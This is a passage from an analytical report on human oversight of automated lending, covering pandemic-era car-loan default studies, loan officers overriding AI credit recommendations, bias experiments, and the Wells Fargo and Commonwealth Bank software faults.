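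Before the pandemic, default rates did not differ significantly between automated and manual loans. Once it began, automated loans were more likely to default than manual ones, by 3.6 percentage points within 12 months, 9.1 points within 24 months and 14.3 points within 36 months.

Khoei also compared all loans from fully automated lenders with all loans from lenders that used both methods. The differences were in the same direction but much smaller.

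| Default within | Gap near the thresholds before the pandemic | Change in that gap after it began | Change at fully automated lenders, relative to mixed lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 (not significant) | +3.6 | +1.2 |
| 24 months | 0.5 (not significant) | +9.1 | +1.9 |
| 36 months | 1.6 (not significant) | +14.3 | +2.6 |

*All figures are in percentage points.*

The fully automated lenders did worst with risky borrowers. Their relative increase in 12-month defaults was 2.6 percentage points larger among borrowers with below-median credit scores than among the rest. In the earlier experiment, software had its biggest advantage with low-score borrowers. A lender that had used those results to decide which loans to automate first would have chosen the ones on which its software would later do worst.

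### Why the pandemic favoured underwriters

Khoei's explanation starts with credit scores, which rose during the pandemic even for people whose jobs were at risk. Forbearance programmes let many people postpone loan payments without damage to their credit record, and government payments helped others keep up with their bills. A model trained on earlier loans still treated a score of 725 as it would have in 2018, even if the applicant worked in a hotel that had just closed. An underwriter could ask about the job, give the score less weight and insist on a larger deposit.

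The loan terms fit this account. After the pandemic began, automated loans near the thresholds became larger than manual ones, in dollars and relative to the value of the car. The borrowers' incomes and other recorded characteristics didn't change in the same way. Khoei concludes that underwriters had become more cautious while the software worked as before. This is an inference from the terms, since the data don't record why an underwriter approved a loan.

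Lenders couldn't quickly retrain their models because they first needed to see how pandemic borrowers repaid. For a loan made in April 2020, they couldn't know until April 2021 whether the borrower would default within 12 months. But a lender can change the rules around a model without retraining it, such as by raising the minimum score for automatic approval. Lenders evidently changed some rules, because interest rates on automated loans rose relative to those on manual loans. Loans with higher rates are harder to repay, so the increase may itself have caused some of the extra defaults.

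Lenders could also have sent more applications to people, but according to Khoei, they moved only 2.6% of their lending from software to underwriters. Underwriters already had full workloads, and the industry was short of trained staff. New recruits need time to develop judgment, and even experienced hires have to learn a lender's policies and get to know its dealers. Fully automated lenders had no underwriting department to expand.

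The 2.6% figure is doubtful, though. Khoei's regression appears to measure a change at fully automated lenders, which had nobody to take over the decisions, but Khoei describes the result as a shift at lenders that used both methods. A chart also shows the automated share staying nearly flat from 2018 to 2022. The evidence that lenders moved little work to people is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact amount.

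When Khoei extended the analysis to three years after the start of the pandemic, the gap between automated and manual loans narrowed. Khoei attributes this to lenders retraining their models on new data. The economy was also returning to normal, which would have made even the old models more accurate.

### How far to trust the threshold estimates

The 14.3-point estimate applies only to loans whose route changed when they crossed a threshold, about 6 in 100 in the pandemic years. Because that share is so small, the method multiplies a difference of roughly 0.8 percentage points in the default rate by about 18 to get the estimate. If anything else that affects defaults also changed at the threshold, the method multiplied its effect by the same amount.

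The estimate can't apply to automated loans in general, even near the thresholds. Software approved about a third of the loans near the thresholds, so if automation had added 14.3 percentage points to the default risk of each one, at least 4.8% of all the loans there would have defaulted within 36 months. The actual rate was 2.7%. The estimate can only be right for borderline applications that would have gone to an underwriter if their score had been slightly lower.

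It is also imprecise. Khoei's standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 to 26 percentage points for the 36-month result, and the 12-month result is significant only at the 10% level. The pre-pandemic estimates are just as uncertain, so they don't show that people and software were equally good. An advantage as small as the 1.6 points in the randomised experiment could easily have gone undetected.

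The estimates for loan terms are another reason for caution. Taken literally, they mean that automated loans became almost 70% larger than comparable manual ones, and that the amount lent, as a share of the car's value, rose by 57 percentage points. Changes that big are hard to believe for ordinary new-car loans near the same credit score. If the method exaggerates the change in loan terms, it may also exaggerate the change in defaults.

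*When Models Fail* is an unpublished job-market paper, which a doctoral candidate presents when applying for academic posts, and its results changed considerably between drafts. In the July 2025 draft, the sample near the thresholds had 13,924 loans and the 36-month effect was about 6.3 percentage points. That draft reported no significant change in loan size or interest rates and presented this as evidence that lenders hadn't adjusted. By September, the sample was 13 times larger, although the period was only about three times as long, and changes in loan terms had become the main evidence that underwriters had adapted.

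Comparing whole lenders avoids the problems of the thresholds, but the mixed lenders had riskier customers. Before the pandemic, 8.3% of their loans defaulted within 36 months, compared with 2.2% at fully automated lenders. Khoei's averages imply that defaults fell overall for loans made after the pandemic began. If government support helped the riskier customers most, defaults would have fallen more at the mixed lenders even if their underwriters had made no difference. Khoei compares borrowers with similar incomes and credit scores, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

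The effect is probably real, because the two comparisons have different weaknesses but agree on its direction. Its size is much less certain.

### Online lenders that stopped lending

A lender without underwriters can also respond to a shock by switching its software off. In *Models behaving badly*, Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025) used daily data from March 2020 to study a platform that connects small businesses with online lenders. Applications more than doubled at their peak, and the applicants' credit quality improved. The lenders at first offered almost the same terms as before, even to businesses heavily exposed to the pandemic, but many of them then stopped lending on the platform.

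An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (2021), found that the chance of receiving an offer fell from 48.2% to 14.4% during March 2020 for applicants with similar characteristics. The number of loans made in the last week of the month was 80.3% below its February level. Lenders answered applications at least as quickly as before, so they weren't simply overwhelmed.

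The 2025 paper attributes the collapse mainly to lenders realising that their models might no longer be reliable. The 2022 revision of the earlier paper puts more weight on lenders' funding. Online lenders have no deposits and depend on investors and credit lines, and they can lose that funding when existing borrowers struggle to repay. Lenders with the riskiest customers tended to stop first, while more cautious lenders kept making offers to some of the applicants the others had turned down. That pattern suggests a shortage of funds, because doubts about an applicant's prospects should have affected every lender.

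If the main problem was a lack of money, underwriters would have made little difference, since they can't lend money the company doesn't have. Banks kept lending to small businesses, but they had both deposits and staff who knew their customers, so their example doesn't show which mattered more.

A lender that halts its software has a human on the loop. Halting it prevents wrongful approvals, but the lender then refuses everyone, including sound businesses that need money to survive the month. A lender with spare underwriters could have them identify some of those businesses while the software is off.

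### What a reserve of underwriters might be worth

These studies suggest that a lender loses something by keeping people involved in loan decisions in ordinary years, but may gain much more from them in a crisis. The experiment gives a rough idea of the loss, and Khoei's two sets of estimates give a wide range for the gain.

Suppose a lender makes 100,000 car loans a year and lets underwriters decide 10,000 of them. Across all its loans, 4.7% default within 36 months, the average in Khoei's full sample. If the underwriters' loans default at the relative rate found in the experiment, they will produce about 32 more defaults in an ordinary year than if the software had made the decisions. At an assumed loss of $10,000 per default, and with underwriters paid $41 per loan as in the experiment, using underwriters for these loans costs $730,000 a year.

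In a crisis year, the gain depends on which of Khoei's estimates is closer to the truth:

- If underwriters lower the default rate on their 10,000 loans by 2.6 percentage points, they prevent 260 defaults. After their pay, the lender gains $2.19 million, so the reserve breaks even if one year in four is a crisis year.
- If they lower it by 14.3 points, they prevent 1,430 defaults. The lender gains $13.89 million and breaks even with one crisis year in twenty.

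Shocks as large as the pandemic happen much less often than one year in four, so the reserve loses money under the lower estimate. It might make money under the higher estimate, but that estimate applies only to borderline loans, and a lender would struggle to find 10,000 of them. The calculation also leaves out the underwriters' fixed salaries and the benefit to borrowers who would have avoided a default or received a loan that the software refused.

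The calculation assumes that underwriters help only with the loans they decide themselves. Inflated credit scores, much like a shared fault, can affect many loans at once, so underwriters who reported them could also improve decisions on the other 90,000 loans. Neither the experiment nor Khoei's study tested whether underwriters report such problems or whether lenders act on the reports.

A lender can't hire this reserve of underwriters when a crisis starts, because training takes too long, so it has to give them real applications in ordinary years. Giving them simple, low-risk loans costs the lender least, because people did about as well as software on those in the experiment. But underwriters who see only easy cases get little practice with risky borrowers, whose loans were the hardest for the software to judge in the pandemic.

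## Loan officers who can overrule the algorithm

In the car-loan studies, either software or an underwriter made each decision. Many lenders instead have an AI make a recommendation that a loan officer can change. The officer can improve on the AI's decisions by correcting some of its mistakes and leaving its other recommendations alone, even without being better than the AI overall.

### How often an override has to be right

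Suppose an AI gets 100 of 1,000 loan recommendations wrong. A selective officer overrides 80 recommendations, of which 60 were wrong. That leaves 40 of the AI's errors and adds 20 new ones, so the total falls to 60. A sceptical officer overrides 250 recommendations, of which 80 were wrong. This officer corrects 80% of the AI's errors instead of 60%, but adds 170 new errors to the 20 that remain, so the total rises to 190.

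Overriding a wrong recommendation saves L, and overriding a correct one costs M. If a share q of an officer's overrides fall on wrong recommendations, the overrides gain money on average when q × L is greater than (1 − q) × M, which simplifies to:

q > M / (L + M)

If both kinds of error cost the same, more than half of an officer's overrides must be right for the bank to gain. In lending the costs are rarely equal. In the earlier figures, a default costs the bank £6,000 and turning away a good borrower costs it £500. An officer who turns refusals into approvals must therefore be right more than 92% of the time for the bank to gain, while one who turns approvals into refusals needs to be right only about 8% of the time. If the bank also counts the £1,000 that a wrongly refused borrower loses, these thresholds become 80% and 20%.

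A bank sees repayments only on the loans it makes, so it can measure q when its officers approve applicants the algorithm refused, but not when they refuse applicants the algorithm approved. The bank may therefore be able to tell from its own records whether its officers are too generous, but not whether they are too strict.

### When the AI's reasons don't fit the case

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which evaluators worked with an algorithm to assess loan applications. They varied how much information the evaluators had about each applicant and whether the evaluators could see the algorithm's reasons. The joint decisions were better than those either made alone, though the gain differed across the four combinations.

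The algorithm was highly accurate, so following it was usually the right choice. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the gains came from a fairly small number of cases where evaluators corrected a specific mistake. When evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too often, their decisions got worse.

Overrides were most useful when the algorithm's stated reasons seemed inconsistent, which Wang and colleagues call self-contradiction. For example, a system might recommend refusing an applicant while listing a steady income and a clean repayment record among the main factors. An officer who notices this has reason to doubt that recommendation. Judging applicants differently from the algorithm is a weaker reason to override it, because the researchers found that such differences led to more disagreement but not to better decisions.

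Seeing the algorithm's reasons made evaluators' overrides more selective and more effective, though not much more frequent. According to Lu, wrongful refusals fell without a significant rise in wrongful approvals. This is encouraging because lenders most need their officers to be right when overturning refusals. But Lu gives only the direction of the change, and a lender would need to know its size to judge whether the reviews were worth their cost.

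A related experiment at a large Asian microloan company suggests that giving reviewers the machine's reasons is not enough. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that reviewers did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had only a large amount of information or only the machine's explanations. When they had both, the default rate was significantly lower than under machine-only decisions. Lu and Zhang conclude that the combination made reviewers think again and connect newly noticed details with others they had overlooked. For example, an officer who reads that irregular deposits raised an applicant's risk score can learn more from that explanation if the file also contains the invoices behind the deposits.

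Loan officers may search for information in a similar way without an AI. In *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (2022), Miao Liu found that a machine-learning model was much better than loan officers at processing hard information, such as income and account balances. The officers focused on striking signals, such as large jumps in cash flow, and used these red flags to decide where to look for soft information. An AI's explanation could direct an officer's attention in the same way, provided that the officer has a source of soft information to check.

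### A lender that brought loan officers back

A Chinese lender to small businesses has tried three ways of dividing loan decisions between people and AI. Loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and the lender fully automated them from 2021 to mid-2023. It then hired experienced officers from other institutions to make the final decision after seeing the AI's recommendation. A new 24% cap on its interest rates had made it harder to charge risky borrowers enough to cover losses. Stronger competition also led the lender to seek a broader range of customers, for whom soft information was probably more important.

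In the lender's current system, described in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the AI analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends approval or refusal, along with a credit limit, an interest rate and a term. The lender assigns each application to an officer at random. The officer spends about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, then sets the final terms and records the reasons.

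The researchers studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers offered a credit limit of 161,846 yuan at 14.5% interest for about 25 months, while the AI had recommended 126,947 yuan at 18.2% for about 17 months. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of these loans.

The lender earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan under the AI's terms. The officers therefore raised profit on average, but their effect varied widely. As a share of each loan, their contribution averaged only 0.2%, and they reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans.

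### Estimating what the AI would have earned

Nobody knows how these borrowers would have behaved under the AI's terms, so Chen and colleagues had to estimate it. In one example, the AI recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan.

The researchers assume that the borrower would also have drawn half of the AI's limit, or 50,000 yuan. They halve the repayments of principal, recalculate the interest at the AI's rate and convert the payments to their value on the day of the loan. The lender earned 5,933 yuan under the officer's terms and would have earned 3,491 yuan under the AI's. They count the difference of 2,442 yuan, or 2.4% of the amount actually drawn, as the officer's contribution.

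However, the AI's terms would have earned 7.0% of the amount lent, while the officer's terms earned 5.9%. The officer's terms earned more in total only because the lender lent twice as much. If it could have lent the other 50,000 yuan to a similar borrower on the AI's terms, it would have earned 6,982 yuan in total, more than it earned on the officer's terms.

On average, officers approved 27% more credit than the AI recommended, but profit was only about 9% higher. Differences in the credit limit also explain far more of the variation in the officers' contribution than differences in the interest rate or the term. The officers' changes therefore suit a lender with spare money and too few borrowers. A lender short of funds would care more about profit per yuan, and by that measure the AI's terms may have been better.

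For loans the AI would have refused, the researchers assume that the lender would have lent the money to other borrowers at the average interest rate on the previous month's loans. They still use the original borrower's repayment record, so a default by that borrower also reduces the AI's estimated profit. The researchers credit the AI for suggesting a smaller loan but not for recommending a refusal.

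This assumption matters less here than it might elsewhere, because the lender nearly always recovers at least the principal. About 16% of the loans counted as defaults, which the lender defines as a payment more than ten days late, but very few led to a permanent loss. China doesn't allow personal bankruptcy, and the lender may contact a borrower's relatives or business associates to press for payment. A wrongful approval can therefore be profitable for the lender while seriously harming the borrower, and the profit figures don't include that harm.

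The study also covers only approved loans, because privacy rules prevent the lender from keeping data on applicants it rejects. Chen and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect their comparison. According to the lender, officers rarely reject an application that the AI has approved, so in nearly all the missing cases the officer and the AI both rejected the applicant.

That is reasonable for measuring what the officers changed, but it leaves out sound borrowers whom both the AI and the officer refused. Without them, nobody can calculate what share of the AI's mistaken refusals the officers caught, or tell whether officers were good at choosing which refusals to overturn or simply overturned most of them.

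### What made the officers better or worse

The officers' written reasons provide unusually direct evidence about soft information. Chen and colleagues trained a language model to sort the comments by topic. The officer's contribution, measured as a share of the money lent, was 0.46 percentage points higher when a comment mentioned that the borrower's family would help with repayment. It was 0.44 points higher when the officer explained a lawsuit or an unusual movement of cash, for example by noting that a rise in debt had paid for a house renovation that was now complete. Comments about the business's prospects and referrals from existing clients or acquaintances were each associated with a gain of about 0.2 points.

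Officers' decisions were worse in other circumstances. Their contribution was 1 percentage point lower when they came from the same province as the borrower, which suggests favouritism. It was also lower for applications from remote regions, where officers have more trouble supervising the local staff who prepare the files. The lender displays officers' progress on a large screen in a meeting room, and those who were behind on approvals did 0.7 points worse.

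Before 1 July 2024, the lender didn't explicitly consider loan quality when it evaluated its officers. From then on, it gave equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their loans from the previous 12 months. The table compares the officers' contribution in particular circumstances before and after the change.

| Circumstance | January–June 2024 | July–December 2024 |
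|---|---|---|
| Officer noted family support | +0.20* | +0.79 |
| Officer noted business prospects | +0.02* | +0.47 |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | −1.57 | −0.31* |
| Application from a remote region | −0.88 | −0.20* |
| Officer behind on approvals | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had processed | −0.35 | −0.74 |
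| Decision made at a peak hour | 0.00* | −0.60 |

*Differences in percentage points of the amount lent. An asterisk marks a figure that is not statistically significant.*

After the change, officers apparently made better use of soft information and showed less favouritism, but did worse when they were busy or behind on approvals. At about the same time, the lender also separated its loan department from the department that finds new customers, so the new evaluation may not explain all of these differences.

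Chen and colleagues treat borrowers' loans from other lenders and officers' requests for documents as signs of algorithm aversion. One officer told them that "we have better judgement than the model", so some aversion probably existed. But having other loans is a fact about the borrower, and that result mainly shows that officers did worse on complicated cases, as the car-loan underwriters did. Officers who asked for a document that the AI had already processed could have been distrustful or just careful. The effect of these requests was no longer significant when the researchers analysed all the circumstances together.

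Together, these circumstances explained only about 3% of the variation in the officers' contribution. They can help a lender decide how to pay, supervise and schedule its officers, but they are of little use in judging whether a particular override is right.

### Where private knowledge still helps

Soft information is worth less if the AI can find the same facts elsewhere. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested this in *Machine + Man* with 428 companies that give trade credit, letting business customers pay for goods later. All used a platform whose AI scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. The researchers gave half the companies a slider, initially set to the AI's recommendation, and asked them to adjust the limit using their expertise and private information.

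Companies without the slider could still depart from the AI's recommended limits, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. Companies with the slider increased their departures by 18% more than the others did, and their customers' payment behaviour and credit scores then improved more.

The improvement came entirely from private firms that had neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. For all other customers, the extra discretion made no measurable difference to credit risk. A social media account apparently gave the AI enough information to remove the advantage of human discretion, even for private firms with little published data, once the standard example of borrowers only a person could judge. Today's models can process far more information than the 2019 system could, so discretion may now help with fewer borrowers.

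Discretion led suppliers to take on worse credit risks when they were competing for the same customer, but the companies with the slider also gained more orders from those customers. An override that looks like a mistake when judged only by predicted late payment may be a deliberate attempt to win business. A lender has to decide what it wants overrides to achieve before it can judge whether they are right. Costello sits on the platform's advisory board, although the random assignment makes it harder for that connection to affect the result.

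### Discrimination that survives review

European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI partly to prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by European Commission researchers that tested whether oversight has this effect. They asked 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany to each make 12 choices between two applicants for a loan or a job.

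The researchers simulated the loans with a trust game, in which they lent each of 528 members of the public 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30. The money tripled, and the borrower could return any amount or nothing. The applicants repaid 108 units on average. For the hiring version, the same people added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had repaid more or completed more sums.

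Some professionals chose without AI. Others saw recommendations from either a discriminatory AI that used gender and nationality or a fair AI that ignored both. The discriminatory AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this second group which AI they had and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not change how often the professionals followed the recommendations. They favoured women and Germans without an AI, and men and Germans with the discriminatory AI. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as much with either AI as without one.

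They didn't follow either AI closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by accepting every recommendation. So reviewers can override an AI very often and still pass on its discrimination if they don't mainly override the discriminatory recommendations.

The experiment probably understates what a loan officer can do, because the professionals saw only the facts the AI had used and couldn't question an applicant. A trust game also measures willingness to return money rather than ability to repay a debt. But inexperience doesn't easily explain the result, because the participants had relevant jobs and 55% of them often used decision-support software at work.

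*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that crowdworkers assisted by an AI consistently made fairer decisions in a loan-prediction task than the AI alone. Giving them explanations along with disclosures was not an effective way to make the outcomes fairer. The participants weren't financial experts, and some of the loan data were synthetic.

The two findings are compatible because they involve different comparisons. The European professionals treated women worse with the discriminatory AI than without an AI. But they accepted its clear recommendations only slightly more than half the time, so their choices were probably less biased than the AI's own. Human review can reduce discrimination without removing it, and women can still be rejected because of what remains.

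Reviewers may also avoid learning that an AI discriminates. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants decided whether to approve real loans of $10,000 from a private US lender. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants became more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have maximised profit. When their bonuses depended on repayment, participants still wanted the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations. They avoided explanations less when these were purely financial or left out the borrowers' demographics, which suggests that they preferred not to know about the discrimination. If a bank pays reviewers for good repayment and makes explanations optional, few reviewers may read them.

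Sometimes the reviewer is the source of the bias. A Chinese lender that makes loans secured on cars first gave its officers algorithmic credit scores as advice, then let the algorithm decide unless an officer overrode it. According to *Does FinTech reduce human biases?* (2025), the change substantially reduced the gap in how much local and non-local borrowers could borrow against a car's value, without widening the gap in their default rates. Officers made only modest adjustments to the algorithm's decisions, and starting from those decisions gave them less opportunity to act on their own assumptions about non-local borrowers. If the algorithm had favoured local borrowers, the same reluctance to adjust its decisions would have preserved the bias.

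### Large errors and trusted advice

Reviewers can have a good average catch rate and still miss the worst errors. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe an experiment in which 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, used short profiles to predict other people's results in a maths test. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people, and some students could adjust the estimate.

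The participants' adjustments made the final predictions less accurate, although the decline was not statistically significant for estimates from the model. They adjusted estimates with large errors less often than those with small errors, and by smaller amounts. If loan officers behave the same way, a bank whose reviewers catch 60% of errors will avoid much less than 60% of the losses.

The students weren't bankers, and a short profile gave them little chance of spotting a large error. A loan officer with a bank statement should more easily notice that the software has recorded only a tenth of an applicant's income.

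Human involvement can also change how customers respond. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at one of Germany's largest savings banks, where an AI produced advice on investing in personal loans and bankers had the final say over it. The bankers changed the advice significantly without lowering its average quality. The researchers then gave customers money to invest and randomly assigned them advice from the AI alone or from a banker working with the AI.

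Customers followed the banker's version more closely, especially for riskier investments. Those who received the same advice with a label that mentioned only the banker followed it about as much as those who knew about the AI. A further online experiment suggested that customers felt more comfortable with a person involved, but not that they expected better advice.

In this case, following the advice left customers better off. If the advice were bad, the same trust would do harm. Suppose 40% of customers follow a harmful recommendation from an AI, and 50% follow it when a banker has signed it. The banker then has to catch at least a fifth of the harmful recommendations to keep the number of harmed customers from rising.

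### Why the results differ

Reviewers did best when they had information that the AI lacked. The Chinese officers could ask an applicant about a lawsuit, and the trade creditors dealt directly with firms about which little was public. In the radiology experiment, seeing patients' clinical histories improved the assessments, but seeing the AI's predictions did not. The students in Zurich and the professionals in the Commission's experiment had almost no information beyond the AI's, so their overrides mostly reflected their preferences or guesses.

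Extra knowledge does little for the lender if an officer has a reason to ignore it. Officers at the Chinese lender did worse when they fell behind on approvals, and Chan's participants avoided explanations that might have cost them a bonus. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and putting its interests ahead of their own views of fairness. A bank can't count on such reviewers to resist a discriminatory policy they believe it wants.

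Acquiring the extra knowledge also costs money because it takes officers' time. The 1,044 yuan that Chinese officers added to the average approved loan doesn't account for their pay. It has to cover the time spent on a half-hour meeting, the written report, and meetings with applicants the officer refused. If officers approve one applicant in three, they spend an hour and a half in meetings for each loan they approve. The lender could shorten the meetings, but it would then lose some of the soft information that made the officers useful.

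In *Crediting Humans*, a study of German consumer lending, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) warn that institutions may place a person in the process mainly so that someone is responsible for the outcome. Workload, stress and fatigue can leave that person little real influence over the decision. The researchers propose recognising the handling of special cases, such as the electrician's, as a separate role for reviewers.

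Even reviewers with enough time need to know when to override the algorithm. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed asked for better guidance on this and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the same research, recommends clear guidelines for overriding, continuous monitoring of the results, and data for reviewers on their own performance and possible biases.

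The lending experiments suggest that such a guideline could tell officers to override the AI when its data lacks a specific fact or its reasons conflict with the file, and to write down which of these applies. A general feeling that the applicant is reliable would not be enough. The officer who approved the electrician's loan could point to the broken wrist and the recovery in work since then.

The bank can also use the written reasons to check which kinds of override work. It could find, for example, that borrowers repay well when an officer overturned a refusal because of an illness, but not when the officer relied on a promise of family support.

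## Wells Fargo's mortgage software and an error repeated for years

Between 2010 and 2018, software at Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, refused help to hundreds of struggling mortgage borrowers who qualified for it. These refusals looked like any others, and an officer can only write down a reason for overriding a decision if something about the case looks wrong.

The software used formulas written by people, not machine learning, and applied them to each borrower. The case still shows what happens when many decisions share a fault. This fault should have been easier to find than one in an AI model, because anyone with the rules and the borrower's papers could calculate the right answer.

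### The error and its growing count

A loan modification changes the terms of a mortgage so that the borrower can afford to keep paying. After the financial crisis, the US government's Home Affordable Modification Program required participating banks to test whether borrowers in default qualified for a modification before foreclosing (taking and selling the home). According to the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2021), filed by seven borrowers, the bank had to offer a trial plan if the modified loan would be more profitable than the unmodified one, and had to make the new terms permanent if the borrower completed the trial.

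One input was the attorneys' fees for the foreclosure, and the scheme limited how much of them could count. According to Gibbs Law Group and Paul LLP's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval of Proposed Class Action Settlement* (2020), the software added the limit to the actual fees instead of using it as a cap. For example, if the fees were $1,200 and the limit $2,000, the software would have used $3,200.

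Wells Fargo disclosed the error in August 2018 and set aside $8 million for affected customers, Fortune (2018) reported. Three months later, Wells Fargo's *Form 10-Q* (2018), a quarterly report to investors, raised the numbers because a wider review had found related errors. The first error lasted from April 2010 to October 2015, and the related ones from March 2010 to April 2018. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave a much higher total in its *Consent Order* (2022), which the bank accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

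| Date | Customers affected | Completed foreclosures | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | About 625 | About 400 | $8 million set aside |
| November 2018 | About 870 | About 545 | – |
| December 2022 | About 3,200 accounts | – | About $77.2 million |

The last row includes every account with a wrong outcome, so it may cover more kinds of harm than the first two. Even so, the bank had trouble working out whom its software had harmed.

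### From the fee to the foreclosure

A reviewer who opened an affected file would have seen a believable legal fee, such as $3,200, and could have found the error only by checking the law firm's invoice. Borrowers couldn't have noticed it, because Wells Fargo never charged them the inflated fee.

Wells Fargo could have found the fault by comparing the average fee in its modification software with the average in its billing records, which presumably held the correct fees. The averages would have differed, and nobody would have had to judge individual borrowers' cases. A person recalculating individual cases could also have found the error if they started from the invoice, but rerunning the bank's own software would have produced the same wrong answer.

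The eligibility test also made the fault harder to notice, because an error like this can put a wrong number in many files while changing the decision in only a few. Suppose a modification would leave the lender $1,500 better off, and the extra $2,000 in fees counts fully against it. The software calculates a loss of $500 and rejects the modification. A borrower whose modification would leave the lender $10,000 better off still qualifies despite the same error.

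The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, found a separate fault at Wells Fargo. A loan-decision tool had miscalculated escrow, the money a lender collects for property taxes and insurance. The fault affected 76,720 accounts but led to only about 184 wrongful refusals of loan modifications, or one for every 417 accounts (OCC, 2016). A check of 300 of those accounts that looked only for wrongful refusals would have had a 49% chance of finding none. Checking the escrow figures would have exposed the fault almost at once, so sample checks should cover the inputs as well as the final decision.

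This may help explain how Wells Fargo misjudged its fee problem. The CFPB found that the bank learned of the problem in late 2013, reviewed it and concluded that it didn't affect borrowers' chances of a modification. If the bank looked at a modest number of files, it could have found many wrong fees and no wrong decisions. Rerunning every past refusal with the correct fee would have been safer, and this takes little work when the rules are already in software.

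The borrowers who were refused were all behind on their payments or about to be, and many such applicants really don't qualify. Asking again didn't necessarily help. According to the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint*, Wells Fargo refused Ethan Ryder of Cincinnati in February 2012 and again that June, then told him in January 2013 that he had no options left. For some government-insured loans, the borrowers' lawyers cited a federal rule that requires lenders to consider every month how to avoid foreclosure, but a review that uses a faulty formula can repeat the same mistake each time.

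Complaints would have been weak evidence of the error. Borrowers could not object to a fee they had never seen, only to the refusal itself. The 870 refusals over eight years averaged only about two a week, at a bank that says it serves one in three US households. The CFPB thanked members of the public whose complaints helped it detect some of the bank's illegal conduct, but it didn't link those complaints to this error. To find the error through complaints, the bank would have had to recalculate some of the disputed refusals from the original documents.

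A case reviewer would have been much more likely to catch another error that the CFPB describes. From 2013 to 2018, the bank wrongly recorded about 190 borrowers as dead and so never considered them for modifications that required no application. Anyone who opened one of those files might have noticed a recent phone call or letter from the borrower. But the software had excluded these borrowers before any assessment, so a rule requiring human review of every refusal might not have covered them.

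The bank's last chance to prevent the worst harm came just before foreclosure. Ryder sold his home 18 months after the first refusal, so the bank had plenty of time to recalculate the result. An employee could have done this during a short pause before each foreclosure, using the invoice and the scheme's written rules. The pause would have achieved nothing if the employee had only confirmed that the software had refused the borrower.

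### Why finding the fault did not stop it

The *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* alleges that employees discovered the error in August 2013 and reported it to senior management. Their report led to a review that found no harm and then to a repair that only partly worked.

Wells Fargo turned down Maureen Mann in November 2013, three months after the alleged report to management, and she sold her Seattle home the following May. The bank corrected the first error in October 2015. Eight weeks later, Jose Aguilar and Elizabeth Manley's home went to auction. The bank later wrote to them and the others to apologise for the faulty calculation. Correcting the code protects only people the software assesses afterwards, so to help those it has already refused, a bank must also suspend their foreclosures and reassess them.

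In March 2018, Wells Fargo discovered that its repair hadn't worked and that it was still failing to offer some borrowers modifications. The bank could have found this out much sooner by keeping a set of cases that the old software got wrong, calculating the right answers by hand and running the cases through the repaired version.

Wells Fargo's internal checks were still inadequate after the software error ended. According to RegReport's *Wells Fargo fined $250 million over loss mitigation deficiencies* (2021), the OCC found three years after the public apology that the bank's internal audits still didn't cover every aspect of the loan-modification problems the bank already knew about.

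### Unreported cash at Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank of Australia had a similar fault in its cash deposit machines, but the bank bore most of the direct cost. The machines accepted up to A$20,000 at a time, and Australian banks must report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency. *Commonwealth Bank Blames Coding Error for Alleged Breaches of Money-Laundering Law* (Fox Business) reports that AUSTRAC alleged the bank failed to provide 53,506 of these reports over almost three years from November 2012. Commonwealth Bank of Australia (2018) admitted filing them late.

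Each deposit looked normal here too, and customers had no reason to complain because the money reached their accounts. But the bank could have counted the large deposits each day and compared the total with the number of reports it sent. The two should have matched, so the bank could have found the fault from even one day's figures. AUSTRAC also alleged that the bank didn't assess the machines' money-laundering risk until mid-2015, three years after introducing them.

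Bright Law's *Case Note* reports that the Federal Court of Australia ordered Commonwealth Bank to pay A$700 million. The penalty covered several failures, and Bright Law's *AUSTRAC settles CBA AML/CTF civil penalty action* cites a press report that attributed A$125 million of it to the late reports, or about A$2,300 each. Commonwealth Bank could still file the missing reports, though investigators had lost the chance to act on them in time. Wells Fargo could not complete a loan modification once it had sold the home.

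### What compensation could replace

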